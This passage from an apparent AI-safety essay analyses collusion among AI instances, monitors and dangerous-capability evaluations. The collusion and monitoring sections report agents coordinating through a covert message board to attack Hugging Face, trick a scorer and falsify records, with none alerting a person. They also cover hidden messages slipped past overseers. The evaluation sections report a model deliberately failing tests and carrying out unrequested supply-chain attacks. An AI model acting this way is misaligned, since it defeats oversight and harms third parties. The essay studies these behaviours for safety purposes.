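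Most filters on single outputs would need rebuilding because, like the insurer's verifier, they depend on a fixed task and a preset path. Some could still be used at the edge of the system to check messages and data before they leave the company. Even filters that still worked would need new thresholds. At the invented rates above, a monitor that raised a manageable 10 false alarms over 1,000 claims would interrupt a single agent 100 times.

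Trajectory monitors lose less of their value in the opposite case, where a company buys one expecting agents but keeps using bounded services. The company could apply the same method to a month of claims as though they were one long run, which might catch the 2 percent underpayments that a check on each letter would miss.

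## Collusion among AI instances

Many of the monitors a company could use to watch the software-maintenance agent are themselves AI models, and some may be copies of the model they watch. Such a monitor protects the company only if it reports what it finds. AI instances (separate running copies of models) collude when they act together, against their overseers' intent, in a way that defeats a check one of them was meant to provide. In the insurer's pipeline, a drafting model and a checking model would be colluding if the drafting model underpaid policyholders and the checking model noticed but let the letters through to help it.

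### Shared mistakes, teamwork and high prices

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of collusion. It divides failures among AI agents into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people don't want them to. Under this definition, agents can collude even if none of them had the job of checking another. The paper also lists seven risk factors for these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, problems of commitment and trust, weak security between agents, and "emergent agency" (goals or abilities that a group has but none of its members has alone).

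Two models that merely make the same mistake are not colluding. The insurer can find such correlated errors by adding letters with known mistakes to the queue. That test is less reliable against collusion, because a colluding monitor might catch the planted mistakes and pass the real ones.

People often want AI instances to cooperate. Copies of a model that share notes on a software project are doing their job, but they would be colluding if they used the notes to tell the reviewing copy what to overlook.

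Economists also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all non-monopoly markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models as price-setters in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). The models set prices above the competitive level, although nobody had designed them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which summarises a 2026 version of the study, contrasts it with earlier experiments on Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which prices are most profitable. Language models take instructions in ordinary language and work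 in many settings, so companies could plausibly use them to set real prices.

The high prices in these markets show that bounded services can act against customers' interests without exchanging any message that a monitor could intercept. They are not collusion in the narrow sense, because no model in these markets is assigned to check another.

### Why more monitors may add little

Suppose each monitor catches a share q of harmful actions, independently of the others, and the company uses n monitors. Suppose also that there is a probability c that all the monitors side with the agent. The share of harmful actions that they miss is

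M = c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.5 and the monitors never collude, ten of them miss about one harmful action in 1,000. If c is 0.1, ten monitors miss slightly more than 10 percent, and a thousand would still miss 10 percent. These values are invented, but they show why collusion is a central question for both services and agents. A company can improve safety by adding cheap monitors if instances don't collude, but if they sometimes do, extra monitors soon stop helping and the company has to reduce c.

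Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for making advanced AI safe use one system to attack, criticise or oversee another. These proposals depend on the systems having different objectives, and very few researchers have tested whether the proposals withstand collusion.

### Drexler's conditions

In Section 20 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that people can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent "oracles", which are systems that answer questions. The usual objection to relying on oracles is that one might deceive people in pursuit of its own goals, and a second oracle, asked to evaluate the answer, might go along with the deception. Drexler assumes that developers can limit what information each oracle receives, but not that any individual oracle is trustworthy. He then lists the circumstances that help or hinder collusion.

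| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| There are few actors | There are many actors |
| Collusion works even if some actors refuse | Collusion fails unless every actor joins |
| The actors are similar, for example in history and objectives | The actors are diverse, and some have opposed objectives |
| They decide repeatedly and can all see one another's actions | Each decides once, and most actions are hidden |
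| They all know these facts, and know that the others know them | They lack shared knowledge of much that matters to strategy |

Drexler claims that sensible engineering would produce what the right-hand column lists anyway. To get good answers, engineers would have several different systems propose them and diverse critics look for faults. Any one critic could expose a deception. Proposers and critics would have independent or opposed objectives. Engineers would also use fixed copies with no memory of earlier cases, and would give each system only the information its task requires.

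He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer one another's existence and decide to cooperate without any contact. He replies that such systems would also infer that some of the others were unlike them and had the job of catching them, so they would conclude that deception was too risky. He later restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where oracles answer critical questions inside larger AI organisations.

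Drexler claims that some arrangements resist collusion, so critics can't refute him by describing one that doesn't. Their stronger reply is that very capable systems could predict one another well enough to cooperate whenever it benefited them, even if people had set them up to compete. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* goes further and argues that AIs with different goals could ally without any unusual theory of decision-making and without reading each other's code. For example, two systems that disagree about everything else might both prefer less human supervision.

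On an intermediate view, a large, carefully designed group of AI systems can make collusion very unlikely, but two unconstrained systems would almost certainly collude once they became capable enough. If so, the common arrangement of one agent and one reviewer is the wrong safeguard to rely on.

Hammond and colleagues discuss a further difficulty with copies of one model. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But an agent that faces a close copy of itself might still cooperate, because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Hiding actions and removing memory therefore give less protection against collusion when the agents are alike.

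### The conditions in three systems

Three cases are relevant here: the insurer's pipeline with models from different developers, ten copies of one model that each check every letter, and the maintenance agent with subagents and a reviewer that share its weights (the parameters set in training).

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Claims pipeline | Ten checking copies | Agent, subagents and reviewer |
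|---|---|---|---|
| Many actors | No, only a few calls per claim | Yes, but all have the same dispositions | Usually only a few |
| Collusion fails if one refuses | Yes, if any checker can send a claim to the handler | Yes, if one copy can hold a letter; no, if a majority decides | Only if the reviewer can stop the job or reach the engineer |
| Diversity | Yes | No | Only in their instructions |
| Single, hidden decisions | Yes, because no memory carries over | Yes, if each copy works alone | No, they share files and notes for days |
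| Little shared knowledge | Mostly | Partly, since a copy may guess that the others are copies | No, the reviewer reads the agent's own account |

The pipeline resists collusion best, in large part because of two bounding assumptions, that its components differ and that its runs are short and without memory. The first would no longer hold if an insurer bought one model for every step. Neither holds for the agent, so its reviewer is poorly placed to resist collusion, though it won't necessarily collude.

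Giving every checker the power to stop the work does not require the AI to be bounded, so it can be used with agents too, but it increases false alarms. If each of ten independent checkers wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless letters, together they will stop 9.6 percent of them. A majority vote would avoid most of these false alarms, but a scheme could then succeed even if several checkers refused to join.

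### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to leave messages for one another on shared internal infrastructure, and used the messages to organise an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main participant was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models ran with reduced safeguards.

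OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI control, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. They took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI defined the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events occurred.

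In that time, roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task it could not complete in the permitted way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board.

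An agent with a large remaining budget then became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Agents developed rules for placing a hold on shared equipment or vetoing a plan. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others useful information.

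Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing tasks they couldn't complete. An AI classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found interest in the scorer in 97, interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Early coverage by Fortune (2026) in July had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. That explanation was incomplete but had some basis. The researchers had no time to check the AI's classifications closely, and they consider the two main motives hard to separate.

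The agents also mistakenly believed that OpenAI was using a scorer that would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they put much of their joint effort into defeating it.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none tried. Some of those that considered it reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it.

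### What the incident implies for Drexler's conditions

Four of the conditions that favour collusion were present. The agents were very similar, since about 95 percent were instances of the internal model and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They interacted for days on a board they could all read, and they knew the others were agents working on the same benchmark. The attack also went ahead without the agents that refused.

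The number of agents was the only factor that should have made collusion harder, but it seems to have made it easier. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even over a very long run. Large numbers protect people mainly by making it likely that at least one agent will report the collusion. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. But copies of one model are not independent, and if one decides not to report, the others will probably decide the same.

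OpenAI had tried to create two of the disrupting conditions, hidden actions and little shared knowledge, by isolating the agents. The isolation had already failed once, in June, when agents left messages on the same kind of infrastructure. OpenAI erased those messages when it replaced the system on 6 July, but a new message board appeared two days later. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack and was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

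This evidence counts against Drexler's claim that natural designs provide the conditions that protect against collusion. The natural way to carry out a large test was to run many copies of the best available model on shared equipment, which created most of the conditions his table lists as favoring collusion. The evidence does not refute his argument, which concerns diverse question-answering systems rather than thousands of near-identical agents with tools.

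### Coordination on a task or collusion against a monitor

The agents colluded by Hammond and colleagues' definition, because they cooperated where OpenAI wanted them not to, but not by the narrower one, because none of them had the job of checking the others. They were coordinating on a shared task, fooling a scorer that they took to be an outside opponent. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions. The falsifications that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer. There were only rare and weak signs that they wanted to evade people.

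The incident is therefore indirect evidence about monitors. It shows instances helping unfamiliar instances even when this lowered their own scores, which is the disposition that would make a monitor unreliable. But a model explicitly told to report misconduct may behave differently from one that comes across it while pursuing another goal. Training may also explain part of the behaviour, because an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

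The investigation itself was a more direct, though accidental, test. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, including some from other instances of the same model that had joined the attack. It found a great deal of incriminating evidence, and the researchers noticed no specific lie. However, it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A monitor that shares a model with the agent can evidently be useful, but a company should not treat its reassurance as independent evidence.

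OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not assess this claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit.

### Diversity, limits on communication and detection

Research on diversity among monitors should keep most of its value whether AI arrives as bounded services or autonomous agents. An insurer can buy its checking model from a different developer, and so can a company that uses one integrated agent for everything else. Researchers don't yet know much about which differences between models matter. Two models from OpenAI cooperated readily in July, so using a second model from the same developer may achieve little. Pricing research has begun to address a related question. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines collusion in markets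 where the language models differ. A useful experiment on monitors would give models from several developers a chance to cover for one another and measure how often each pair does so.

Limits on communication are more useful with bounded services than with autonomous agents. Code already controls what each call in the pipeline receives, so the insurer can easily keep the checking model from replying to the drafting model. The maintenance agent, however, needs files, tools and often the internet, any of which can carry messages, as the internet did in AISI's hacking exercise. A company can still give the monitor separate infrastructure and block its replies to the agent, so research on those measures applies to autonomous agents too.

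Even then, the agent may hide a message in the text that the monitor reads. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model hid information for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 percent and GPT-2 never. Success rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, and copies of one model might well share such knowledge. These models are old, and the trend suggests that current ones would do better. Rewording each message before the monitor reads it may destroy hidden content, but watermarks, which rely on similar patterns in text, have proved surprisingly hard to remove this way.

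Detection matters most in an agent world, where companies can do less to prevent instances from communicating. *Colosseum* (2026) is one attempt to audit AI systems for collusion. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of future incidents to establish whether model instances colluded. Searching for messages between instances would have exposed the July board, but it can't reveal cooperation that needs no messages. Detecting tacit price coordination in a services world requires examining prices and margins instead, a method that would do little to protect a software project.

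An easier project is to give every instance a clear way to alert a person and train it to do so. This makes it easier for a single defector to disrupt collusion, and it works the same way for a claims checker and a subagent. In the July transcripts, almost none of the agents looked for a way to alert a person, which suggests that the training matters more than the channel.

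## Dangerous-capability evaluations of models, pipelines and agents

How much monitoring a model needs depends on how much damage it could do. Before release, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether it could do serious harm, for example through cyber-attacks or weapons development. They compare the result with a threshold, a level of ability set in advance. If the model reaches it, they have to decide what safeguards it needs, who can use it, or whether to release it.

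OpenAI followed this sequence with GPT-6 Astra. In testing, Astra broke out of a web browser's sandbox to run commands on the machine underneath, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that the model met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It then had to provide safeguards, during development and before deployment, against malicious people using Astra to attack well-protected systems and against Astra taking unauthorised action itself.

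Thresholds can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In November 2026, METR published an investigation based on deep access to the company. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but the range is wide enough that someone else could read the same evidence differently.

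### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do unasked. The software-maintenance agent may be able to break into a payments company's server, but whether it would try this because a login had failed depends on its propensities. OpenAI's first danger, malicious users, depends mainly on capability. The second depends on both, because a model that tends to overstep its instructions does little harm if it lacks the skill.

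Capability and propensity tests need different designs. To measure capability, testers try to get the system's best performance by giving it good tools, plenty of time and clear instructions, and they may switch off its safeguards. To measure propensity, they set an ordinary task that leaves room for misconduct and count how often it occurs. If a system fails a capability test, that is weak evidence that it is harmless, since somebody else may find a better prompt or tool. Good behaviour in a propensity test is mainly evidence of how the system will behave in similar situations.

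Capability tests seem likely to keep their value whether services or agents dominate. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, that skill is dangerous whether a criminal uses it through a chat window, a company builds it into a pipeline or an agent uses it on its own initiative. Since services and agents largely share foundation models, one test of the model could cover all three cases. But if the skill depends heavily on the scaffold around the model, a test of the model alone may miss it.

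### How the harness changes the score

The clearest recent evidence that scaffolds matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, in which the system has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two harnesses. The Standard harness, used for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

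| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and the better run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose improvement came from the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

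Comparisons between models can therefore be very misleading. Many news stories, including TNW's launch coverage, as it admits, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory, and a short run without memory is one of the bounding assumptions. The same model might therefore lack an ability in a service that starts afresh with each claim but have it in an agent that works for days. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a tester with a weak harness can seriously underestimate a model, but it can't show how much memory would add to a dangerous skill, because it is a set of harmless games with fixed rules.

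In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. Scaffolds had a large effect on accuracy and cost, but earlier work had rarely allowed a fair comparison of models, because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, so testers can't assume that the highest setting gives a model's best performance.

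Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the run logs and found that scores could overstate or understate an agent's capability. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, while Claude Opus 4.1, told not to guess, had withheld correct answers it had found. One scaffold had leaked test data to the agent, so the researchers discarded its results after paying for the runs. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, a kind of harm that benchmarks rarely detect or penalise.

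### The unit of testing

A developer that wants to know whether a model crosses a danger threshold should test it in the strongest scaffold that a determined user could plausibly build. A weak result in the insurer's pipeline wouldn't show that the model is below the threshold, because another customer could run the same model in a loop with a command line and memory. Results from strong agents generalize more safely to services. If a model can't carry out an attack with good tools and several days to work, it probably can't do so while extracting policy numbers.

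An evaluation result can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that much of the recent advance in coding probably comes from code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses, and less from larger models. If he is right, a better scaffold released after the test could raise an old model's capabilities above a threshold. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace the model behind an API endpoint without notice, so customers may not be using the model the evaluator tested.

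An insurer that uses a developer's model in its claims pipeline needs to test what the complete system can reach with its own tools and data, because the developer can't know this. The insurer has no reason to repeat the developer's weapons tests on the pipeline. Models that are each safe alone can also be harmful in combination, so testing services one at a time may miss what a person or an orchestrator could do with several of them.

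### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do on their own is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation.

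1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
3. It chooses a scaffold for the model using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
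4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. It reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

If t is the human time for a task and h the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 1, a value invented for simplicity. The agent would then have an 80 percent chance of success on a task of 2.5 hours and a 20 percent chance on one of 40 hours.

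A time horizon of 10 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and a colleague who knew the code would often be quicker.

When METR measures a task's length, it counts only work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same reasoning applies to a thousand insurance claims. The time horizon thus measures the ability to sustain work on a single long task, which the maintenance agent needs and the claims pipeline hardly uses.

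### Why recent values are unreliable

The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

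The method needs some tasks that the model usually fails, because these determine where the curve falls. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence about the model's upper limit. Long tasks are also expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the collection contains.

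The same multiple of a time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

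Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, and that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 or 95 percent. This is a strong objection if the question is whether a company can rely on the agent, but it is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance, three independent attempts will succeed at least once 87.5 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

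Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and reports that agents do worse on messier ones.

OpenAI's internal figures support the critics' view of how capable agents are. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate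 the length of real tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. However, OpenAI's figures for the two task lengths had been 23 and 13 percent in March, so success on real work was also rising quickly.

METR has since revised its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse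 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This difference matters for safety because many dangerous tasks have a clear test of success. A program written to break into a computer either works or doesn't, so hacking is probably among the fastest-improving abilities.

### A simulated network and attacks nobody requested

AISI, the UK government body, tests models' hacking ability at two scales. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a software flaw. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI also uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to overcome. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in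 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to do so.

If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would have to succeed at each step about 95 percent of the time to finish the attack 20 percent of the time. In practice an agent can retry a step or find another route, so the range tests persistence and recovery as well as skill. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 percent. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

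The narrow tasks are informative about both services and agents, because a criminal could combine the individual skills by hand. The range is mainly informative about agents, because it tests whether a model can combine the skills itself, and therefore whether an attacker needs expertise or only a goal.

Both of these tests measure capability, since AISI told the models to attack. In September 2026 AISI reported a propensity test, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people depend on. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran the test with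 OpenAI's cyber-attack filters switched off.

OpenAI's own alignment tests, by contrast, found that Astra did better than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Socket has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against supply-chain attacks, but it correctly notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent findings.

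These results can all be correct, because a model's propensities depend on the situation. A model might respect a clearly stated target and still attack an outsider when that looks like the best way to finish its task. Skill may also explain some of the increase AISI found. If Sol and Astra tried equally often but Astra was better at hacking, Astra would complete more attacks. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help separate propensity from skill.

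### Which tests keep their value

Biology and cyber tests often measure uplift, meaning how much a system improves a person's ability to do harm compared with other available help. Self-replication tests check whether a system could copy itself to new computers and keep running there without its owner's help. The ratings below are judgements based on the bounding assumptions.

| Test | Value in a services world | Value in an agent world |
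|---|---|---|
| Biology uplift | High | High |
| Cyber uplift | High | High |
| Long-horizon autonomy | Low to moderate | High |
| Self-replication | Low | High |
| Unrequested harmful actions | Low to moderate | High |
| Accuracy on one task | High | Low |

Uplift tests transfer well from services to agents because they don't assume the system follows a preset path or runs only briefly. A few accurate answers about a pathogen could help a dangerous person, and it makes little difference whether they come from a chatbot or from an agent halfway through a project. The tests still need some additions for agents, because a question-and-answer test can't show whether a system could manage the later practical stages of a project, where a person with only a chatbot might give up.

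Tests of long-horizon autonomy and self-replication matter less when AI is delivered as bounded services, because code rather than the model determines the next step. But someone who obtained the model behind a service could build an agent around it, and the developer could use autonomy tests to learn in advance how much that person could do. A company that runs only fixed workflows would learn little about its own products from a self-replication test. Tests for unrequested actions are most useful when a system has many actions to choose from.

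Accuracy tests are the best suited to services. If the extraction step reads the amount correctly in 99 percent of claims, the insurer can expect about 10 wrong amounts in 1,000 claims and can decide whether its handlers would catch them. The same figure is much less useful for an agent. With a 1 percent chance of error on each of 200 steps, only about 13 percent of runs would be error-free, but the agent might notice and repair most of its mistakes or build several days' work on one of them. The company would have to test whole runs to find out.

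### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests lose value if the model can tell that it is being tested. A model that recognised a capability test could deliberately fail it, and one that recognised a propensity test could behave well until release. GPT-6 Astra deliberately failed capability tests without being detected when OpenAI set up adversarial conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", the company's term for written reasoning in which a model considers how its work will be scored or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. It asked readers to weigh its results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

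Searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested can show that some models recognise some tests, but it can't rule out that a model recognises a test without writing it down. This limitation is greater for Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Recognizing a test may also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that takes a simulated network for a game might attack targets it would leave alone in reality, so AISI's 29.2 percent could overstate how often Astra would attack real targets. But an agent can also mistake a real target for part of an exercise, so its restraint toward targets it believes are real offers limited protection.

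Even if a model does not recognise a test, training on similar situations may improve its behaviour only in those situations. OpenAI therefore states in its revised card which of its alignment evaluations it built after training. It also explains how its honeypot test, which gives the model a planted opportunity to misbehave, relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident.

The objection applies more strongly to tests of agents than to tests of services. The insurer can test its pipeline on last year's claims, and each model call would receive the same kind of input as in normal use. To test the maintenance agent convincingly, the company would have to imitate a working code repository, its history, the engineer's messages and the websites the agent might visit, possibly for days. One inconsistency could reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Replaying recorded work from real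 deployments avoids some of these difficulties, but the imitation fails once the agent does something the original agent didn't.

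## Interpretability for single models and for pipelines

A test can show that a system gave a wrong answer without explaining why. Interpretability research looks for the explanation in a model's internal computation by studying activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes an input. Tracing records what passes between a system's components, such as prompts, answers, tool calls and their results. A model's written reasoning is one of its outputs, so collecting it counts as tracing.

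The two methods find different faults. Suppose a policyholder writes the date of an accident as 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. The insurer's extraction call copies the date correctly, but the classification call reads it as 4 March, before the policy began, so the pipeline rejects a valid claim. Someone studying the extraction model's activations would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the hand-off, where nobody specified a date format. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can come from interactions among components that all work as designed.

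### Drexler on opaque parts in a visible system

Drexler thinks that deep learning may well stay opaque and that it would be unwise to count on being able to interpret future systems. Section 9 of his report argues that people can still understand and control a system built from opaque parts, because they can decide what each part receives, what it is trained to do and what it passes on.

His argument begins with the claim that a component cannot use information that was absent from its inputs in both training and use. It can infer some things it was never told, but only within limits. For example, no system that knew physics but no language could work out the text of a Wikipedia article. The restriction applies across the whole system, even if nobody can decode the messages between components, because a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have.

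Limits on time and computing power add a second restriction, because a system that must do one task within those limits has little capacity left for unrelated abilities. Developers can also give a component access to a good external tool during training. Drexler expects the component to use the tool instead of developing the same ability internally, so each use of that ability will appear as a call to the tool.

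The pattern of a system's calls to other services can reveal what it is doing, which Drexler describes as a kind of "mind reading". A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it called a service for synthesising neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how the system or the service worked.

The part about information still holds for facts about a particular case. The drafting call cannot reveal a policyholder's medical history if the code never gives it the medical file. The part about abilities holds up less well today. Drexler wrote that abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, would be "reliably absent". That is reasonable for a vision system trained from scratch, but the insurer's extraction step may run on a foundation model that can prove theorems and write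 malware. Such a model also needs fewer outside services, so the pattern of its calls reveals less about what it is doing.

### Lee's case for tracing

*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) concludes from Drexler's picture that a system of services is easier to interpret than a single AGI agent. Services communicate through defined channels, so engineers can trace a bad result to the service that caused it and shut that service down or retrain it. Lee also suggests building services that predict how other services will perform. For instance, if a map service predicts that a journey will take 30 minutes, another service can compare this with the actual time and alert engineers when the gap grows.

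If an error in training makes one model produce wrong output, that output still reaches the models that use it, even though their parameters stay the same. So Lee is wrong to say, in one step of the argument, that the error will not compromise the later models because the models are static after deployment. If the extraction call misreads £1,400 as £4,100, the letter will offer £4,100.

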